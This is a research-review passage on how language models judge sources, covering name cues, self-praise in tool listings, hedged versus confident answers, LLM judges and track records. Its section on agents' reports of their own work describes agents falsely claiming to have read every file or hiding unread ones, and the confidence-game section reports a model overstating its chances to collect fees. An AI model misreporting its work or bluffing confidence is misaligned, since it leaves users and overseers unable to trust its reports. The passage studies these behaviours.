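In real listings, a source is more likely to have a name than a label such as "a Black participant", and a name can suggest several things at once. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested what language models inferred from the names it used. The models identified the intended race every time, but many also inferred social status. One model read 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, while Qwen read none that way. No model read a white-coded name as lower status. If the first model preferred white-coded names, it could be responding to race, class or both.

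Different cues for the same group can also produce different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which the choice of cue changed the size and direction of the measured bias. A test that finds no effect from names therefore doesn't rule out an effect from explicit labels, or vice versa.

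Asking the model what it associates with a name is a useful check on the test but can't replace it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a model may link a surname to an elite university without favouring that surname in a later decision. Testers can guard against the quirks of a single name by using several for each group, as Gillani and Baig did with four first names and four surnames for each combination of gender and ethnicity. To separate race from class, they would also need names that differ in only one of the two, or profiles that state the person's background outright.

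## Testing what a source says about its own quality

A publisher's name or a doctor's title can reflect what other people know about the source, but a self-description is only the source's own claim. When Skyline Weather calls itself "A world-class weather forecast tool", the Nairobi agent should estimate how many bad services would write the same sentence.

### What a free claim is worth

Suppose half of forecast services are right 80% of the time and the other half 60%, so the average is 70%. If 90% of both the good and the poor services call themselves "world-class", an agent's estimate of a service's accuracy stays at 70% after reading the phrase. If only 60% of the poor services used the phrase, the odds that a service using it was good would be 1.5 to 1, and the estimate would rise to 72%.

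An unreliable agent can advertise the same quality as a reliable one, because the claim costs nothing to make and nobody can prove it false. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, compares this to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Callers see the same advertisement from both agents, so they can only give each an average amount of trust. The reliable agent then earns nothing extra for the computing and testing that make it reliable. In Mittal's model, providers of reliable agents stop investing or leave, which lowers the average further. Honest claims stand out only if keeping up a false one costs more than it earns, for instance because callers test agents or remember their failures. The argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no new experiments.

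A source's numerical ratings of itself are no safer to trust than the adjectives it uses. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which inflated their own quality scores. A rule that always chose the agent with the highest score picked one of those three every time. The quality of its results averaged 0.55, against 0.68 for choosing at random. But Prakash also varied the number of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggerations and the number of agents to choose from, and the rule did worse than chance in only 10 of 36 settings. Self-reported scores can still help if few agents exaggerate, or if they exaggerate only a little. The rule also treated every score as accurate, which a language model doesn't have to do.

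So claims that anyone can make freely are sometimes informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that such talk generally works well and the view that it is never credible. Much depends on what the source would gain by lying. A weather tool whose listing reads "Coverage: locations in the United States only" will lose requests about Nairobi, so the agent has little reason to doubt the claim. The agent has less reason to believe a tool that calls itself "world-class", because that claim doesn't lose it any requests.

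### Praise and checkable facts

Wang tested whether models give praise less weight than a checkable fact. The main evidence comes from two studies of two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Both studies were preregistered, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. An earlier exploratory study covered five models.

In each preregistered trial, the model saw one request and two tools and had to call one of the tools. Both listings described the tool's function in the same words. Wang then added praise or a specification to one listing and used filler to keep the lengths equal. A script checked that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool could do. The table shows how many percentage points each addition raised the tool's share of calls, averaged over both list orders. The figures cover 11 applications for nano, such as weather forecasts and email, and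 three for mini.

| Added to the listing | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
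| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

With all four kinds of praise, the tool's share of nano's picks rose from 53% to 96%, and its share of mini's picks rose from 47% to 90%. In the applications held back for the final check, the increases were 35 percentage points for nano and 31 for mini. Wang calls these results provisional because independent raters had not yet confirmed that the praise contained no factual claims.

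A single superlative worked about as well as the specification. For nano, the specification's effect was 3 points smaller than the superlative's, with a plausible range from 9 points smaller to 3 points larger. In Wang's later analysis of mini, the two effects were nearly equal, though either could be up to 10 points larger than the other.

The 9 km figure deserves somewhat more weight than the phrase "world-class", because a provider that invents a figure risks being caught, while one that calls itself "world-class" risks nothing. However, the agent could not test the figure during the trial, and a fine grid doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In a related test in the exploratory study, Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to a listing that already had sales language, and its pick share fell by 2 points. But three of the four models in this test already chose the sales-heavy listing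 almost every time, so there was little room for an increase.

The 43-point effect need not reflect much trust, and it doesn't harm the user when the tools are otherwise equivalent, but it gives every provider a reason to praise its own tool. In a later calculation, Wang found that stacked praise (all four kinds together) multiplied the odds that nano would choose a tool by about 23. If only one of two equal tools carries this praise, the other gets about 1/24 of the picks, or 4%, instead of half. If both carry it, each gets half again. So each provider is better off adding praise whatever its rival does, and once they have all added it, the agent can't use it to tell which tool is better.

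### When praise beats suitability

Wang tested whether praise can do harm by adding it to a tool that could not do the job. In the weather application, the models were asked for a Nairobi forecast. The praised tool covered only the United States, while the tool without praise covered the whole world. Neither model ever chose the praised tool when it covered the wrong region or language, as in this application. Nano was tested on seven such applications and mini on one.

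Numeric limits were different. In the email application, the user wanted to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in one message. The two listings differed as follows:

- **Praised tool:** "Quite simply the finest email sending tool anywhere", followed by three more sentences of praise, the description of its function and "Maximum recipients per message: 3"
- **Plain tool:** the same description of its function and "Maximum recipients per message: 500"

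Nano never chose the three-recipient tool without the praise, but chose it in 20% of trials when the praise was added. Email was the mildest of the four numeric cases in the main set. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model chose the tool with the inadequate limit, first without praise and then with all four kinds.

| Task | Inadequate and adequate limits | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
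|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB, 2 GB | 50% → 80% | Not tested |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results, 20 results | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| Invite 40 people | 5 attendees, 100 attendees | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
| Email 120 people | 3 recipients, 500 recipients | 0% → 20% | Not tested |
| Average | | 16% → 51% | 0% → 21% |

The averages combine two different problems. Nano chose the wrong file tool half the time even without praise, apparently because it failed to compare megabytes with gigabytes. In the search task, it mostly chose correctly until praise was added. All of mini's errors came from the search task, where the shortfall was only ten results. Wang suspects that praise causes the most errors when the limit is in different units from the request or only slightly too small, but six applications, including two held back for the final check, are too few to establish this.

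Wang separated numeric limits from other limits after seeing the data. In the preregistered test, which combined them, stacked praise raised choices of the unsuitable tool from 6% to 18% for nano and from 0% to 14% for mini. Under the plan, the hypothesis counted as supported only if stacked praise and at least two kinds of praise used alone each had a significant effect. In the main applications, mini's results met this standard but nano's did not. In the held-back applications, nano's results met it, and mini never chose the unsuitable tool.

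Unlike the earlier comparisons, this one used no filler, so the praised tool's listing was also longer, which may have helped it.

Praise had almost no effect when the praised tool asked for personal data it didn't need. Stacked praise raised the rate at which nano chose such a tool by 3 points and did not raise mini's. But this request stated outright that no personal data was necessary, whereas in the email request the model had to work out that the recipient limit mattered.

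### A weaker response from Claude

The exploratory study used sales copy that was longer than the neutral description and contained some words about capability, such as "fastest". Wang also chose applications in which earlier runs had shown large effects. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much praise matters.

All five models favoured the sales-heavy listing. DeepSeek-V3 chose it 45 percentage points more often than chance, o4-mini 42, GPT-5.4-mini 32, GPT-5.4-nano 31 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 18. Claude tended to choose whichever tool came second, which hid part of the listing's effect, but it was also less responsive in other tests. In one, no single kind of praise moved Claude's choices more than 3 points from chance, while a superlative alone moved those of the three other models by at least 43 points. When one of five tools had a sales-heavy listing,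 those three models chose it every time and Claude chose it 47% of the time.

Claude matched tools to tasks better than the other three models in one case and worse in another. When the sales-heavy tool returned 5 search results instead of 10, Claude chose it in 28% of trials, while the other models chose it in 75% to 100%. When that tool covered the wrong region, Claude chose it in 18% of trials and the others never did.

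Claude did worse in a small test with real advertising copy. Wang paired the listing for Tomorrow.io, a commercial weather service, with the listing for the US National Weather Service. GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude chose Tomorrow.io 33 to 50 percentage points more often than chance. The two services differ in brand and function as well as in tone, so we can't attribute the preference to the sales language.

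### Discounting a source that has a motive

Models can discount a source that stands to gain, at least when the prompt spells out the gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models' judgements with a mathematical account of how a rational listener treats an interested speaker. In that account, the speaker weighs the listener's reward against their own:

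joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The weight λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Suppose an adviser earns a commission of 10 if a client buys Fund A and nothing if the client buys Fund B, and that A is worth 2 to the client while B is worth 6. With λ = 0.5, recommending A is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 to the adviser and recommending B is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. The adviser will usually recommend A even though it is the worse fund, so the recommendation is weak evidence of A's quality. With λ = 0.9, the values are 2.8 for A and 5.4 for B, so the adviser will usually recommend B. If an adviser with this λ does recommend A, A is probably a good fund.

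Wu and colleagues described to language models recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine from four characters, each with four possible incentives. They asked each model how much it trusted the character, how attractive the incentive was and how good the product was likely to be. They then predicted each model's third answer from its first two. The predictions correlated with the actual answers at 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models combined trust and incentives much as a rational listener would.

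Reasoning models did worse, with o1 and o3-mini scoring about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scoring 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to it, but −0.14 when it was helping a user judge a recommendation.

The match nearly disappeared with real adverts. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B the same three questions. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. The match was better for the shortest adverts than for the longest.

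These results suggest that the models could reason about motives but often didn't when the motive was surrounded by other text. But the design may account for some of the drop. All 300 channels had received something for their recommendation, so their incentives probably varied less than those in the invented scenarios, which would lower the correlation. The transcripts also contained information about the product, which a sensible judge would use but the rational account leaves out. And because the test measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, a low correlation doesn't mean the model believed the adverts too much.

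A tool listing is more like the adverts than the invented scenarios because it praises the tool without mentioning the provider's motive. The model choosing a tool therefore has to infer the motive itself. Pointing out the motive may not be enough, since a warning in Wang's exploratory study that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude.

Wu and colleagues tested models that are now old, but newer ones show a similar gap between judging and acting. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 24 tasks such as finding the best offer on a marketplace without falling for a scam. GPT-5 acted as an outside adviser that knew the right answer and tried either to help or to mislead. Misleading advice lowered the models' success rate by an average of 41 percentage points, and helpful advice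 raised it by 20.

The models did not know the adviser's aim, so giving its suggestions some weight was reasonable. But when Robinson and colleagues asked them to score each suggested action from −1 to 1, every model's average score was negative for the harmful suggestions and positive for the helpful ones. So, as in the news-outlet experiment, the models only partly used their own judgements.

Telling a model that a source is useless doesn't fully remove the source's influence either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a predictor had chosen a particular option. The prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Both models still moved substantially towards the predicted option, even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled that option out. If models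 can't ignore an answer from a source they know to be worthless, they may also struggle to ignore a source's praise of itself.

### Agents' reports of their own work

Self-descriptions also include an agent's account of a job it has just done. These reports are more specific than "world-class", and readers can check them against a record of the agent's actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as a company's code or a set of mathematical proofs. They compared each final report with the files the agent had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

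Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. The agent falsely claimed to have read everything in 53% of those incomplete reviews, didn't disclose the gap in another 27%, and admitted it in only 20%.

The results for five of the models show how reliable a claim of completeness is. The last column gives the highest possible share of such claims that were true. It assumes that every complete review said it was complete, because Smyth and colleagues don't report how many did.

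| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed completeness | Completeness claims that were true, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 33% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 69% |

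Across all 12 models, a review that claimed to be complete had at most a 47% chance of being complete. Without any report, the chance was 32%, so the claim raised it by at most 15 points. Grok's claims were the most reliable of the five, but mainly because it so often did not mention the gap.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

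These rates don't apply to agents' reports in general. The study used only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the Claude models look worse. They suggest that training rewards reports that look complete, but they did not test this explanation.

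When an agent hands work to subagents, it becomes a deciding model and the subagents become its sources. Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half of a further 1,200 runs with six models and prohibited them in the other half. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that hid the gap or falsely denied it rose from 81% to 94%, but because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% of runs to about 31%.

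Self-reports can also determine which agent gets the work. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company whose agents described their own abilities when bidding to review a contract. Only one reviewer had access to the policy documents the job required. Across ten models running the process, the work bypassed that reviewer in 149 of 240 runs (62%). The rate ranged from 17% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% with Mistral Large 3. Exaggerated bids were probably not the only cause, because removing time pressure reduced these errors more than any other change the researchers tried.

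## Testing honest uncertainty against confidence

Suppose PlainCast adds "Our forecasts are sometimes wrong" to its profile, and Skyline Weather adds "Our forecasts are always right". If the Nairobi agent then picks Skyline more often, PlainCast has lost work by being honest about its limits.

No published experiment seems to test this directly by giving a model two equally accurate sources and hedging only one of their profiles. Wang found that sales praise makes a model pick a tool more often, but compared the praise with neutral filler, not with an admission of weakness. Prakash came closer in a small test with three Claude models as sources. Sonnet had a claimed quality score of 0.85, Haiku had 0.80, and a second copy of Haiku, which had to answer in one or two sentences, had 0.95. Choosing by claimed score always selected this restricted copy, whose answers averaged 8.90 out of 10, compared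 with 9.30 when the source was chosen at random.

However, a fixed rule made the choice, so no model had to choose between a modest claim and a bold one. Always choosing Sonnet also scored 9.30, so the ten tasks could not distinguish the best choice from a random one.

Most of the evidence concerns hedged *answers*, such as "I'm not sure, but it will probably rain". A hedge in an answer is evidence about one forecast, while a hedge in a profile is evidence about the source as a whole. A model may be right to respond to a hedged answer but wrong to respond the same way to a hedged profile.

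### When preferring confidence is an error

Suppose half of all sources are right 80% of the time and the other half 55%. Suppose also that 60% of the good sources hedge in their profiles, but only 20% of the poor ones do. Three-quarters of the hedging sources are then good, so a hedging source is right this often:

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 55% ≈ 74%

Only a third of the confident sources are good, and the same calculation gives 63% for them. Swapping the two hedging rates reverses the ranking.

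| Who hedges more | Hedging source is right | Confident source is right |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources (60%, against 20% of poor ones) | 74% | 63% |
| Poor sources (60%, against 20% of good ones) | 61% | 72% |

A model that prefers confident profiles is therefore making a mistake in the first case and a sensible inference in the second. To find out whether a preference is an error, a test has to state or show how accurate the sources are. If both profiles report that an outside tester found the service right 80% of the time, a general hedge adds almost no information, and a preference for the confident profile is hard to defend. The hedge should also be general, or concern a limit that doesn't affect the request, because a hedge like "less accurate in the rainy season" is a good reason to avoid a service during that season.

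Models may not use a stated accuracy properly, though. In the experiment with a useless predictor in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, both models moved further towards its answer when its stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. A tester can check for this first with the design used in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). The prompt gives an adviser's accuracy on questions about latitude, and the researchers compare the model's change in confidence with an ideal reasoner's. If a model passes that check, the tester can add the hedge to see whether anything changes.

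Hedged answers need a different calculation. Suppose PlainCast hedges on a third of its forecasts and is right on 60% of those and 90% of the rest, or 80% overall. Skyline never hedges and is right 70% of the time. When the two disagree, the agent should believe Skyline if PlainCast hedged and PlainCast if it didn't. The agent will then be right about 83% of the time, as long as Skyline is no less accurate on the days when PlainCast hedges. An agent that avoids PlainCast because it sometimes hedges will be right only 70% of the time.

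A hedge helps readers judge an answer only if the source hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave four-option questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024). Answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. So a hedge was a fair reason to trust an answer less, even though nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

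An agent can learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "perhaps" or "I think". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. For most models, the order of phrases by estimated confidence was similar from one set to another, partly because unhedged statements kept a stable place in the ranking. When the researchers left those out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

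### Judges that mark down hedged answers

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark, EMBER, to test whether hedges affect the grades. GPT-4o added either a hedge or an emphatic phrase such as "very confidently" to existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. The table shows how often the judges accepted 844 correct answers by GPT-4.

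| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Emphatic answers did no better than plain ones, so the judges were not rewarding confidence itself. Except for GPT-4 Turbo, they mainly penalised doubt. This was an error, since they had the reference answer and didn't need to know how sure the writer was.

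Some of the penalty may reflect a strict view of what counts as an answer, since a grader could read one of the hedges, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", as a refusal. The human graders didn't read the hedges that way. In a sample of 100 answers, their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and emphatic versions and 87.0% for the hedged one. Researchers can address this in the judge's instructions. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tells its judges to accept a correct leading answer "even if hedged with uncertainty qualifiers".

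In a second part of EMBER, judges chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction, without a reference answer. Hedging the right response and making the wrong one emphatic cut accuracy from 77.0% to 52.2% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 93.3% to 90.3% for GPT-4o. The writer's confidence is more relevant when a judge has no reference answer, yet GPT-4o lost far more accuracy when it had one. The second task may have been easy for GPT-4o, since it included instructions such as converting five seconds to milliseconds.

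Hedges affected Llama-3-70B much more in a further test, in which both responses could be right. It preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. As in the Nairobi case, a slight preference may have decided many of these choices.

### Newer judges

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran a similar test on more recent models. They took 500 pairs of answers to factual questions and had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite them so that the wrong answer sounded certain ("It is definitively established that...") and the right one unsure. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

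Confident wording lowered the judges' scores much less than false signs of authority did. When the wrong answers instead contained invented citations and scholarly jargon, the three judges scored 78.8%, 51.0% and 71.2%.

Yin and colleagues did not report the judges' scores with neutral wording, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors the wording caused. Warning the judges about confident phrasing raised Gemma's score to 96.4% and gpt-oss-120b's to 96.0%. But the right answer was always the hedged one, so a judge could have improved just by favouring hedged answers. A fairer test would include pairs in which the confident answer is right. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the missing baseline by measuring bias only on pairs that a judge got right before the wording was changed.

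The questions came from TruthfulQA, a public set released years before these models, so the judges probably knew many of the answers. The Nairobi agent doesn't know tomorrow's weather, so a source's confidence could sway it more.

The effect of confidence on a judge model's verdict depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidate answers more assertive shifted the probability of the judges' verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary prompt. A second prompt reduced the shift to 2 points or less, and a third increased it to between 8 and 14. A result from one prompt therefore can't establish how much a model favours confidence.

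Expressions of confidence can also affect whether a model consults a source at all. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted a phrase of either confidence or doubt partway through models' reasoning. Qwen, Gemma, GLM, DeepSeek and MiniMax models used a tool more often after the doubtful phrase, and the largest differences exceeded 60 percentage points. Whether the phrase changed a model's behaviour on a problem had little to do with whether the model could solve that problem without the tool.

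### An expert who admits ignorance

In the second of Guan's three studies, the source was an expert who admitted not knowing something. Each trial used a scientific or religious belief that a real survey participant held without knowing the mechanism behind it. The model rated its confidence in the belief from 1 to 7 and estimated how likely experts were to understand the mechanism. It then rated its confidence again, supposing that a trusted expert who shared the belief had said either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery" about the mechanism.

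The table shows how far confidence fell. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered in the persona of the participants, and the model figures are the range across all six.

| Belief and expert's answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific, "unknown" | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.24 |
| Scientific, "mystery" | 1.13 | 1.01 to 1.58 |
| Religious, "unknown" | 0.61 | 0.12 to 0.63 |
| Religious, "mystery" | 0.61 | −0.09 to 0.25 |

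In every model, a mystery lowered confidence in scientific beliefs by at least a full point but barely changed confidence in religious ones. People showed the same difference, but it was smaller. The difference also shrank when the models answered as themselves, but they started with much less confidence in the religious beliefs (2.10 to 3.38), so that confidence had less room to fall.

Some loss of confidence is reasonable when an expert admits not knowing the mechanism, because the model's confidence may have rested partly on the assumption that experts understood it. But the expert still held the belief, and people can have good evidence that something works before they know how, as doctors did with aspirin for decades. The study doesn't establish how large the drop should be. It also had no expert who claimed to know the mechanism, so it measures the effect of admitting ignorance but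 not of sounding certain.

The wording of an admission matters. Guan asked three of the models what they thought of the expert, and all three rated the expert higher for truth-seeking, knowledge and curiosity after an admission that used "unknown" than after one that used "mystery". "Mystery" may suggest that nobody can ever find out. A test should include several hedges, because with only one, researchers could mistake the effect of its wording for an effect of honesty.

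### Why sources overstate

If models making decisions penalise sources for hedging, those sources have a reason to stop. Mittal's argument about the market for agents relies on the fact that a false claim carries no penalty. Reputation might seem to solve this problem, because a source that overstates its confidence will eventually be shown publicly to be wrong.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, show why reputation may not be enough to keep an agent honest. In their model, an agent knows how likely it is to succeed at a task and reports either high or low confidence. The user then does the task herself or pays the agent, which keeps the fee even if it fails. If she believed that the agent always reported honestly, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a confident report. The agent could then bluff and collect the fee without harming its reputation.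 Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game, meaning that at least one side could always gain by changing its behaviour.

The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task are equally common, a report of high confidence raises the chance that the task is one the agent will probably complete from 50% to only 64%. A report of low confidence is far more informative, because it raises the chance that the task is one the agent will probably fail from 50% to 96%.

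The same thing happened with real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when the researchers asked directly, and by 19.2 points in the game. The gap in confidence between its right and wrong answers shrank from 28.5 points to 13.9, so a user couldn't correct the reports by subtracting a fixed amount. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the model as it behaved in the first experiment would lose 68% of the benefit of an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could recover less than a third of that loss.

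Exaggeration doesn't always destroy so much information. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play an adviser whose interests differed from the listener's. The models exaggerated by a roughly constant amount, so a listener who knew the adviser's bias could largely undo the exaggeration. The results may differ because these advisers reported a fact they knew, whereas Arghal and colleagues' agent reported its own chance of success.

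Sources can overstate their abilities without any such incentive. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models are overconfident before they start a task, although they are better than chance at telling which tasks they can complete. Training may contribute to this overconfidence, since Zhou and colleagues found that the people whose preferences developers use to train models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A judge that penalises hedges, as GPT-4o did in EMBER, would add to this bias if developers used its grades in training.

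### What people do with confident advice

People also follow confident advice when they have no other information to judge it by. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

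The human graders in EMBER, who had reference answers, ignored hedges almost completely. Both samples were small, but together they suggest that people use a speaker's confidence only when they can't check the answer. That is also a reasonable standard for a model that has to decide, but GPT-4o did not meet it when acting as a judge.

People can become less confident in an answer when a hesitant adviser agrees with them. In *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) gave participants clear evidence and then advice from someone who reached the same answer but sounded unsure. Participants often became less confident, most consistently when they had been much surer than an expert adviser. This can be sensible, because an expert's hesitation suggests that the question is harder than it looks.

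Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens after a confident adviser turns out to be wrong. New participants played 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking up the answer. In one version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. In the last 30, it was confident only when it was right, so participants could have scored perfectly by relying only on its confident answers. They still scored lower than participants whose AI's confidence had matched its accuracy throughout, probably because the early errors had made them reluctant to trust the later, correct answers.

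This loss of trust gives human advisers a reason not to overstate. As *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains, a speaker who sounds certain faces more scrutiny after a mistake, while hedging can preserve credibility. A source used by a language model largely avoids this scrutiny, because the model usually has no record of the source's earlier mistakes unless the prompt includes them.

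## Testing a track record against the description

A tool's listing rarely includes its past results. If we add them, we can give one source the better description and the other the better record, then see which source the deciding model follows. In the Nairobi case, PlainCast could have a plain profile and 18 correct forecasts out of 20, while Skyline could have a profile that describes it as "world-class" and only 10 correct out of 20.

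The record should win easily. Suppose again that half of all services are right 80% of the time and half 60%, and that good services are 1.5 times as likely as poor ones to call themselves world-class. A correct forecast is 4/3 times as likely from a good service as from a poor one, and a wrong forecast is half as likely. The odds that each service is a good one are then:

- PlainCast: (4/3)¹⁸ × (1/2)² ≈ 44 to 1 in favour
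- Skyline, before its description: (4/3)¹⁰ × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 1 to 58, or 1.7%

Calling Skyline "world-class" raises its chance from 1.7% to 2.5%. Getting a single forecast right instead of wrong has a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.67. A model that picks Skyline here is making a mistake, even if these assumptions are only roughly right.

### A bet on a cardiologist or an algorithm

Bo and colleagues ran such a test in mid-2024, alongside the trust ratings described earlier. Each prompt showed ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, next to the actual outcomes, for tasks such as diagnosing heart disease. One predictor was right nine times and the other five. The model had to bet $100 on which of them would get the next case right.

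The table shows how often the models in the original test and in the January 2026 rerun bet on the better predictor. These rates are calculated from the researchers' regression for a typical task.

| Models | Better predictor | Mid-2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Human | 31% | 93% |
| Smaller | Algorithm | 78% | 98% |
| Larger | Human | 68% | 96% |
| Larger | Algorithm | 97% | Over 99% |

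When the human was better, the smaller 2024 models still bet on the algorithm about two-thirds of the time. Yet the 2024 models had rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, which would have led us to expect the opposite mistake. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms, the models as a group had no consistent preference, which suggests that the labels caused the bias.

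By January 2026, the track record had largely replaced the label as the basis for trust. A preference for algorithms may remain, but the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.06). The scores are also close to the maximum. A tester could check whether a label still affects a current model by narrowing the gap between the records to, say, 12 and 10 out of 20.

### Two river forecasters

A record can also affect belief in claims it doesn't directly cover. Guan tested this with the two village river forecasters mentioned earlier, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models almost always consulted the more accurate one. Guan swapped the men's names and varied the order of the log of forecasts and outcomes, so that neither could explain the results.

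Guan then asked the models to rate how likely various claims were, from 0 to 100, when the better forecaster, the worse one or nobody endorsed them. Eight pairs of claims explained events in the village. One pair attributed a summer fever to either the goat pens or the spirits of the burial ground. The prompts never included the true cause.

The table shows how many points higher the models rated a claim when it came from the better forecaster instead of the worse one.

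| Model | New river forecasts | Other facts about the river | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | −1.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Only the first column has an approximate correct value. If a forecast has a 50% chance of coming true, endorsement by a man who is right 90% of the time should raise that to 90%, and endorsement by one who is right 50% of the time should leave it unchanged. The difference is 40 points, or slightly less because the log is short. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this. GPT-5 and Llama gave the record about half the weight it deserved or less, even though they almost always chose the right man to consult.

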